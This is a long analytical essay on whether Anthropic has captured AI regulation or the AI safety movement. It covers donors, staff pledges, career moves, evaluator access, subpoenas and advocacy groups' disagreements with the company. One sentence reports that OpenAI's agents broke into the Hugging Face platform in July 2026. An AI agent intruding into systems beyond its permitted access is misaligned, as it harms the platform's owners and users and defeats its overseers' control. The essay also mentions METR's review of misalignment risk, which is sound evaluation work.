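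In the study, the arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Both are arguments for less regulation, so the study mostly describes the corrosive form of capture. It offers little support for the idea that AI companies are frightening governments into strict rules.

The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Seventy-five came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits, and the other 25 came from a collection that researchers had chosen for being about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article. Before discussing it, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences afterwards.

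Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms change policy. Some of the mechanisms are also ordinary politics. For example, taking part in drafting a law without a legal mandate would cover both Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and Encode's work as a sponsor of the bill. The list is useful for finding conduct that deserves a closer look, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

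### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, answered on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

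Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs, makes the same case at more length in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*. He argues that audits and licences shut out small companies, so that for Anthropic strict regulation is "less a brake than a moat". Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow, and that these would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

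For Sacks to be right, the rules Anthropic supports would have to cost smaller rivals much more than they cost Anthropic, harm the public on balance, and exist partly because Anthropic wanted to hurt those rivals. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry. He compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine. A week later, Amodei said that SB 53 was written to affect only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder.

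The best reply to the charge of capture is that SB 53, the only state AI safety law Anthropic had endorsed by October 2025, has size thresholds that place most of its duties on large companies rather than start-ups. Clark had criticised New York's bill partly because he feared it would hurt smaller companies. Sacks had a stronger case about Anthropic's influence in general, since it had campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws, but Republican governors with no AI company to protect had also campaigned against it.

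By August 2026 there was more evidence for the accusation of capture, because Anthropic was now calling for mandatory testing and a power to block models. It was still implausible that only Anthropic could comply, since Google and OpenAI can afford evaluators just as easily.

### The charge against the EA network

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article suggested that the fellows were drawing policymakers' attention to an AI apocalypse and away from other problems, and that this could benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, the AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico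 that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would therefore entrench them.

The accused here is a charitable funder, not a regulated industry, but Carpenter and Moss accept that other interests can also capture regulation. The critics would need to show that the fellows changed what their offices did, that the public was worse off, and that the funder intended this. If they claim the aim was to help AI companies, they would also need evidence that the funder cared about those companies' profits and not just about the dangers of AI.

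Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that it had any say in choosing, training or placing the fellows, who were recruited by a separate organisation, Horizon. Even if it had, advising an official is not capture. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s, and members of Congress can ignore their advice. A stronger reply is that Congress has still not enacted a licensing law, or any other comprehensive law on frontier AI, so it is hard to point to a policy that the network captured. This reply does not answer the critics' complaint about attention, because a legislator who spends an hour on engineered pandemics has an hour less for discrimination or privacy.

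### The charge that the labs captured the safety movement

Some people in and around the safety movement argue that the influence runs the other way, from the labs to EA. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued that many EA institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because such campaigns might cost them influence inside the labs. Other critics worry about donations from Anthropic's founders and staff, and about friends and former colleagues who work there.

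Capture, as critics describe it, can happen without a conspiracy. Donors who own Anthropic stock may never tell the groups that rely on them what to do. But groups that ask for milder laws may find it easier to raise money and hire people, so they grow faster than the others, and after some years the movement as a whole asks for weaker regulation.

An advocacy group cannot make rules, so capturing one is movement capture, not regulatory capture. A company might want this for the same reason that the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president in 1892 not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public demand for supervision while increasingly taking the railways' view as it grew older. A friendly safety movement could do the same for an AI company. Carpenter and Moss caution that Olney's letter was only a prediction, and that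 people have quoted it ever since as if it proved the commission was captured.

To prove capture, critics would have to show that groups moved towards the labs' positions, that money or personal ties caused the move, and that the new positions are worse for the public. The best reply is that the groups still fight the labs when they disagree. For example, Encode's Nathan Calvin attacked Anthropic's draft bill, and Public First backed Alex Bores after Clark had criticised his bill.

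### Heavy rules or light ones

Sacks's charge and the charge of movement capture both imply that Anthropic is acting selfishly, but they differ on what it would do. If Sacks is right, Anthropic wants protection from smaller rivals, so it would ask for heavy rules with high fixed costs and few exemptions. If the charge of movement capture is right, Anthropic wants freedom from regulation, so it would ask for light rules and hope that safety advocates ask for them too.

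Anthropic's conduct in 2024 fits the second prediction better. It worked to narrow SB 1047 and then gave the amended bill only cautious support, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A company that wanted protection from competitors would have had good reason to support the original bill, which had no minimum training cost. The 2025 disclosure framework and the limits on blocking in the 2026 draft bill also suggest a desire for freedom more than for such protection.

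Anthropic's support for independent evaluations in Massachusetts fits Sacks's prediction somewhat better, but the companies that would have to pay for the evaluations are Anthropic's largest rivals, not its smallest.

A company's interests can change as it grows. In 2024 Anthropic was much smaller than Google and might have found a heavy law expensive. By 2026 it was one of the leading companies and could have gained more from rules that slowed challengers down. Its move towards stricter rules could therefore fit either self-interest or worry about more dangerous models. But critics have to choose which kind of proposal they count as proof of capture, because if light and heavy ones both qualify, nothing Anthropic does could count against the charge.

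### What the thresholds change

A law that costs large companies little and everyone else a lot would fit both accusations. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $5 million a year on safety reports and audits. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue and carry on as before. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue and might close.

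A revenue threshold of $500 million removes most of this problem. The start-up pays nothing, and a company that has just crossed the threshold pays 1%. Amodei seems to have had the accusation in mind when he praised SB 53 for distinguishing between large and small companies, telling KQED that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of" it.

A computing threshold alone is less reliable. If training a model above the threshold costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years, it will cost $12.5 million in six years, and the threshold will cover far smaller companies. The state laws avoid most of this problem by combining the two tests.

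Thresholds give less protection to a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover any developer of large models that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it has nothing to sell yet. Such a company could easily afford a $5 million audit. A power to block models could hurt it much more, because it may have no other product, while an established developer can keep selling its old model.

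Large companies that accept exemptions for small ones may still be acting in self-interest, because they may need the exemptions to get a law passed. Stigler observed that small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

High thresholds therefore weaken Sacks's charge considerably, at least against the disclosure laws. But they don't answer the critics who say the labs want freedom from regulation, since a law can exempt every start-up and still require very little of Anthropic.

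### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has in effect accused some of its critics of having been captured by Elon Musk's rival lab. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company, and it suspected that he was backing its critics.

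A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the subpoena asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to fit the bill with other standards.

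Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog, wrote that he would happily have answered "man I wish" to a question about Musk's money. His group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) adds that OpenAI asked for the identity of every donor, and that insurers later refused to cover Johnston.

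Asking about Musk was reasonable in at least one case, since he was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. It is much harder to see why a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure required Encode's correspondence about a safety bill. Another group reportedly received a demand for its documents on SB 1047. Calvin considers this intimidation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that it "doesn't seem great". A judge also expressed concern about how much OpenAI was asking for.

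If Musk had given Encode money, that would have been a reason to check whether its positions had changed afterwards, but it would not have shown that SB 53 was a bad law. Still, such suspicions are harder to dispel when groups keep their donors private.

### Agreement, compromise and shared error

Capture is only one of several reasons an advocacy group and an AI company might support the same bill. They may simply agree. Encode and Anthropic both wanted large developers to publish safety plans, and Encode had backed stronger rules before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A group that honestly agrees would keep its view if the company changed its mind or the donations stopped.

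A group that compromises still wants more than it accepts. The sponsors of SB 1047 kept supporting the bill after the legislature weakened it in August 2024, and Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step while arguing that it was too weak for the whole country. One sign of compromise is that a group says publicly what it gave up and asks for it again later. A captured group would be more likely to stop asking, or to describe the weaker law as what it had always wanted.

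Both sides can also make the same mistake. Nearly everyone who worked on the state laws accepted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a much smaller model can help someone make a biological weapon, the laws will have missed it, although neither Anthropic nor the advocates meant to leave the gap. If AI is much less dangerous than they all believe, the rules may waste money without anyone having plotted it.

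Shared error is the hardest of these to distinguish from capture, because people who work together and read the same research tend to make the same mistakes. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. They count it as capture only if companies set out to shape those views for their own benefit. Outsiders can seldom observe that intention, but they can see how a group acts when new evidence favours a rule that would cost its donors money.

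## Evidence on whether the safety movement has been captured

A safety group might go easy on an AI lab because of money, careers, access to models, or a belief that the lab should succeed. All four connect Anthropic to parts of the safety movement, but they amount to capture only if they led the groups to ask for worse policies.

### Donors who own Anthropic shares

A donor who owns shares in Anthropic loses money if a strict law hurts the company, and so may prefer to fund groups that ask for milder laws. Two of the safety movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

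The size of Moskovitz's stake is not public. Longterm Wiki estimates it at between 0.8% and 2.5% of the company, worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026. According to the wiki, he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit in November 2025. AsiaOne's account of the transfer implied that Moskovitz and his wife had moved all their shares. The wiki's figures are rough, but if they are close to right, he kept most of the stake.

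Giving shares to a nonprofit also removes only part of the conflict of interest. The donor can no longer profit from them, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. A donor who thinks those grants save lives may care more about that than about getting richer.

Tallinn has discussed his conflict of interest openly. He told critics on a forum that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the profits on making it safe. He argued that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him, but acknowledged that his investment could look like approval and said this had given him pause.

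Tallinn's giving is also the best evidence that funders don't simply support policies that serve their financial interests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes his wealth, supported the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI. The Center for AI Policy wanted to require licenses for models like Anthropic's, and PauseAI wants to stop companies from training more powerful ones.

Coefficient Giving, which distributes most of Moskovitz's donations, has not funded PauseAI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused it of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation",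 but he would presumably say so whether or not Elmore was right. Transformer's coverage is more informative, because Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder and Transformer still reported Elmore's accusation and published Shakeel Hashim's attack on Anthropic's draft bill.

### Staff pledges, the share listing and the public benefit fund

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon matter more to the movement than the company's early investors do. In March 2026 Transformer valued the seven co-founders' pledges at about $38 billion, and at the November listing price they were worth $112 billion. Many other employees have probably pledged to give away at least 10% of their income. None of these pledges is legally binding, and much of the money may go to causes outside AI safety, such as malaria nets.

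The listing happened too late to explain what advocacy groups did in 2024 or 2025. Companies usually stop employees from selling shares for some months after a listing, so little of the new money is likely to have reached charities yet. But effective altruists had been discussing the coming donations since December 2025, and a group that hoped to receive some had a reason to be polite to Anthropic.

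At least one safety advocate was not captured. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a charitable fund that would hold 5% of its shares. The next day Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly criticised the company's response to complaints about its draft bill.

Anthropic's proposed fund would receive 5% of the company's shares, worth almost $90 billion at its market value of about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. That is roughly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board could contribute another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. Stockholders had to approve the plan, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the company had not yet decided who would receive the money or govern the fund.

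Anthropic promises not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This should keep the money out of campaigns for particular bills, but the promise alone would not rule out grants for policy research or testing AI models. Anthropic would own the fund outright, so the fund's grants could create a more direct conflict of interest than gifts from individual employees, who may disagree with their employer.

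Some Anthropic employees have already disagreed with the company, or at least with its policy staff. Transformer found that employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who supported AI safety. One was Alex Bores, whose New York bill Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticised.

Nonprofits differ on whether to accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests frontier models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI have not published a policy on donations from lab employees. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, has pointed out that the company's staff could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review its safety claims. The safety policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a reviewer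 that depended on gifts from Anthropic's employees might technically meet that condition.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for some of the strictest AI laws proposed in Washington, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. At first sight, donors appear to have withheld money from a group that the labs would have disliked.

The group began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress. It held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. It needed at least $1.6 million a year. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for donations because the group had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month.

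Green-Lowe wrote that several donors had given six-figure sums in 2024 after one half-hour call. In 2025 he asked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI and two individual donors, and they all turned him down. Some told him they had better opportunities or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding. None gave him a specific criticism he could answer.

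A commenter on the appeal suspected a conflict of interest, since most of the big funders either had investments in AI companies or were close to people who did. The commenter argued that the more effectively a group slowed AI down, the harder it would be for that group to raise money.

The refusals do not fit this theory well. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, so it had no reason to protect Anthropic. Tallinn's fund had supported the group despite having an indirect interest in Anthropic. However, the funders talk to one another, so one influential person's low opinion could have cost the group several grants. Green-Lowe did not say who the third parties were, and may not have known.

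The funders have published little about their side. Funders rarely criticise applicants in public, since this could hurt the applicant and start an argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, complained in *lukeprog's quick takes* of growing misconceptions about what its team funds and why. He was responding to general complaints, not to this case.

Other people have explained some of the reasons. One donor told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this should have favoured his group because its laws, if passed, would do far more good than most. But none was close to passing, and a donor could reasonably have given that more weight.

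A former employee later concluded that the group's own mistakes had mattered more than he first thought. It had hired too quickly, some staff did not suit their jobs, and two founding members left early, including Thomas Larsen, who left within a year because he found political change harder than he expected. Some funders demand more of advocacy groups than of researchers because a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue, while a bad research project usually just wastes money.

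Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, explains Open Philanthropy's caution differently. According to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he thinks Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024 and restricted what the organisation could support. Politico published its articles about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington in autumn 2023, so they may have caused or added to this worry. If so, journalists who accused the movement of having too much influence over AI policy may have helped deprive one of its most ambitious lobbying groups of money.

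Tax law also discourages donations to lobbying nonprofits, which are not tax-deductible and which many foundations cannot make. The former employee guessed that less than 3% of spending on AI safety went to direct advocacy, though he thought the figure could be from 1% to 15%.

The funders may have underestimated the group's ideas. The group's 2025 plan for mandatory audits and a federal power to block models resembled what Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act proposed a year later. The funders may therefore have been wrong to refuse, but their refusals are weak evidence that they were protecting Anthropic.

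### Careers

An advocate who might want a job at Anthropic, or whose friends work there, has a reason not to offend the company. Many people in AI safety still regard a job at a careful lab as a good way to help, whereas in most industries a campaigner who joined a company's lobbying team would lose standing with former colleagues.

Several people have held positions at both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed later that year. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 while making AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI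 and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

People also move in other directions. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to lead work on disease at the OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to Anthropic's main rival. A grantmaker who wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* left Coefficient Giving for the Astralis Foundation, another funder. Larsen went from the Center for AI Policy to the AI Futures Project, where his colleague Eli Lifland has called for a pause. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post was widely read in September 2026, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before leaving the industry.

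Muehlhauser's board seat is the most troubling of these facts, because he had duties to a company while helping to decide which of its potential critics received funding. The other moves are harder to interpret. People who join Anthropic usually thought well of it already, so their later agreement with it does not show that the job changed their minds. Nobody has published a count of moves in each direction or a comparison of people's views before and after they moved.

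### Access to models

Evaluators cannot test an unreleased model without the lab's permission, so they have a reason to avoid conclusions that might lead the lab to refuse them next time. Green-Lowe complained that companies often gave evaluators only a preview version of a model and too little time to test it. Evaluators had little bargaining power because the law did not require companies to give them access.

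Philanthropic money does not remove this dependence. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. But when OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood could investigate because OpenAI brought it in, according to Smith.

METR's behaviour is the best evidence that evaluators can stay independent. In a review published in October 2026, it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. An evaluator trying only to please the company would probably have left out both the criticism and its reason for agreeing.

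Groups that mostly lobby, such as Encode, do not test models, so they have less to lose if a lab withholds access. They still depend on the labs for much of what they know about the latest systems. The Massachusetts bill would help by giving evaluators a legal right of access. Anthropic supports the bill, which a company that wanted to use access as leverage would have had a reason to oppose.

### The belief that a careful lab should be at the frontier

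Many people in the movement think somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do, and that it would be better if the most careful company were among the leaders. They may therefore hesitate to support a law that would hold Anthropic back more than its rivals, even if they have never received anything from the company.

Anthropic relies heavily on this argument. In an October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic's influence on other companies is "hugely more effective" when it is at the frontier. In 2022 he described a more modest aim, saying that Anthropic should build models close to the best ones so that it could study them, but should not race ahead of other labs. Moskovitz believed after talking with him that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees have since said that this was never an explicit commitment.

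By late 2026 Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world. Anyone who supported the company because it had promised to stay slightly behind should have reconsidered. Some did and are now among its fiercest critics. Others now accept the argument for leading. They may have learned from events, as Amodei says he did, or they may have found a new reason to support a company they already liked.

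Mowshowitz gives a reason to think the disagreement is sincere. He writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks its methods can solve the safety problem, and that things look grim to someone who thinks the problem is much harder. People in the movement disagreed about how hard the problem is long before Anthropic had any money to give. But the belief that the problem is manageable is also convenient for anyone who works at a lab or owns its shares.

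### Bengio's call to leave the frontier companies

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says he once held a convenient belief of this kind. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter that Transformer published on 8 October, he writes that for years he told himself the dangers were remote and that others would solve them, which let him continue the research he loved. He changed his mind after ChatGPT's release.

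Bengio addresses the letter to researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He argues that the companies' safety teams do not slow the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says every American lab claims it must develop the technology first because it alone would use it morally, and he rejects that claim. He does not expect governments to regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to.

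Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay at the labs, since employees have far more information and resources than outsiders and may be able to use them to change things. This is the main objection to his advice. If the most worried people left, the labs might become less careful, and fewer people inside could notice a danger and report it. Bengio could reply that worried people have worked at the labs for years without stopping the race.

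Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he wants some of these people to join LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal. The governments of Canada and Germany had just promised it more than $200 million. However, its first donors in 2025 included Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Early investors in Anthropic therefore helped to pay for an organisation whose founder is asking Anthropic's staff to quit. Bengio is one of the most famous scientists in the field and can offend a lab without much risk, so his example is weaker evidence about small nonprofits with few other donors.

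### What the groups did when they disagreed with Anthropic

The table lists times when groups with ties to effective altruism or Anthropic opposed the company, and times when they softened their demands or stayed silent.

| When | Group and its ties | What it did | Opposed Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister charity Open Philanthropy funded | Sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking for a much weaker bill | Yes |
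| August 2024 | The same group, and Encode | Kept supporting SB 1047 after the legislature removed much of what Anthropic disliked | No, softened |
| 2025 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Turned mainly to the security of AI chips, a cause Anthropic shares | No, softened |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Refused to fund the Center for AI Policy and did not explain why in public | No, silent |
| September 2025 | Encode and Secure AI Project | Kept backing SB 53 after it lost its audits | No, softened |
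| 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation, partly EA-funded | Called SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, inadequate as a national standard | In part |
| 2026 | Public First, whose nonprofit received two gifts of $20 million from Anthropic | Spent about $15 million supporting Bores | In part, since Anthropic had criticised his original bill but backed the final law |
| October 2026 | Encode, which has had a grant from Tallinn's fund | Attacked the leaked draft bill and Anthropic's wider conduct | Yes |
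| October 2026 | Transformer, mostly funded by Coefficient Giving | Published one of the harshest reviews of the draft | Yes |

Transformer's and Encode's public attacks on the draft in October 2026 are the strongest evidence against capture. They criticized an important project of Anthropic's policy staff only weeks before the share listing, though they had time to object in private instead. Transformer's review is stronger evidence than Encode's criticism because Encode gets most of its money from outside effective altruism.

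Politics can explain most of the softening. The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 had to accept what the legislature would pass. After the veto of SB 1047 and the election of a president who opposed AI regulation, a group might well have turned to chip security because Republicans would listen. The Center for AI Policy, which had no money from Open Philanthropy, also narrowed its model bill in 2025 to appeal to Republicans. Groups with that funding may have softened their demands for political reasons too.

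Silence is even harder to interpret. A small nonprofit may say nothing about a bill because it has no time to read it, agrees with it, prefers to complain privately, or fears losing a donor. Suppose a captured group would stay silent in nine out of ten disputes, and an independent but busy one in seven out of ten. An observer who initially thought both were equally likely should raise the probability of capture only from 50% to 56% after one silence, but lower it from 50% to 25% after one public attack.

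The table also omits groups that closed or never started. If donors had refused to fund everyone who wanted to stop Anthropic, the remaining groups could freely criticise the company's bills without ever asking for anything that threatened its existence. The groups' conduct is therefore good evidence that Anthropic does not control them, but weaker evidence that its wealth and popularity have not affected which groups survive.

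### The missing evidence

Records of rejected grant applications would help most in judging whether the safety movement has been captured. Funders publish many of the grants they make but not the applications they reject. If they released even anonymous summaries of those applications, outsiders could check whether groups that wanted to restrict Anthropic had less success getting grants than equally competent groups that did not. Outsiders also need to know whether grant-makers who own shares in Anthropic, or have friends or relatives there, take part in decisions about these groups.

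Private lobbying is almost as hard to study, because public filings rarely show what a company or nonprofit asked for. A group could attack Anthropic on social media but accept its position when meeting legislators, or do the reverse. Anthropic was also a private company until the share listing, and it has not published how investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn voted their shares, if they had votes. Those records could show whether these investors ever used their stakes to press for more caution.

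Whether the safety movement has been captured would matter less if it had more donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, asked others to enter the field. According to Transformer, it acknowledged its large share of the money and hoped that newcomers would correct its blind spots. But many of the richest newcomers are likely to be Anthropic employees, whose donations could leave the movement dependent on one company instead of one funder.

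In 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed tests that could settle part of the argument within five years. If the movement is being captured, the writer expects money from Anthropic shares to grow to more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies to grow more slowly than the rest. The writer will admit being wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.
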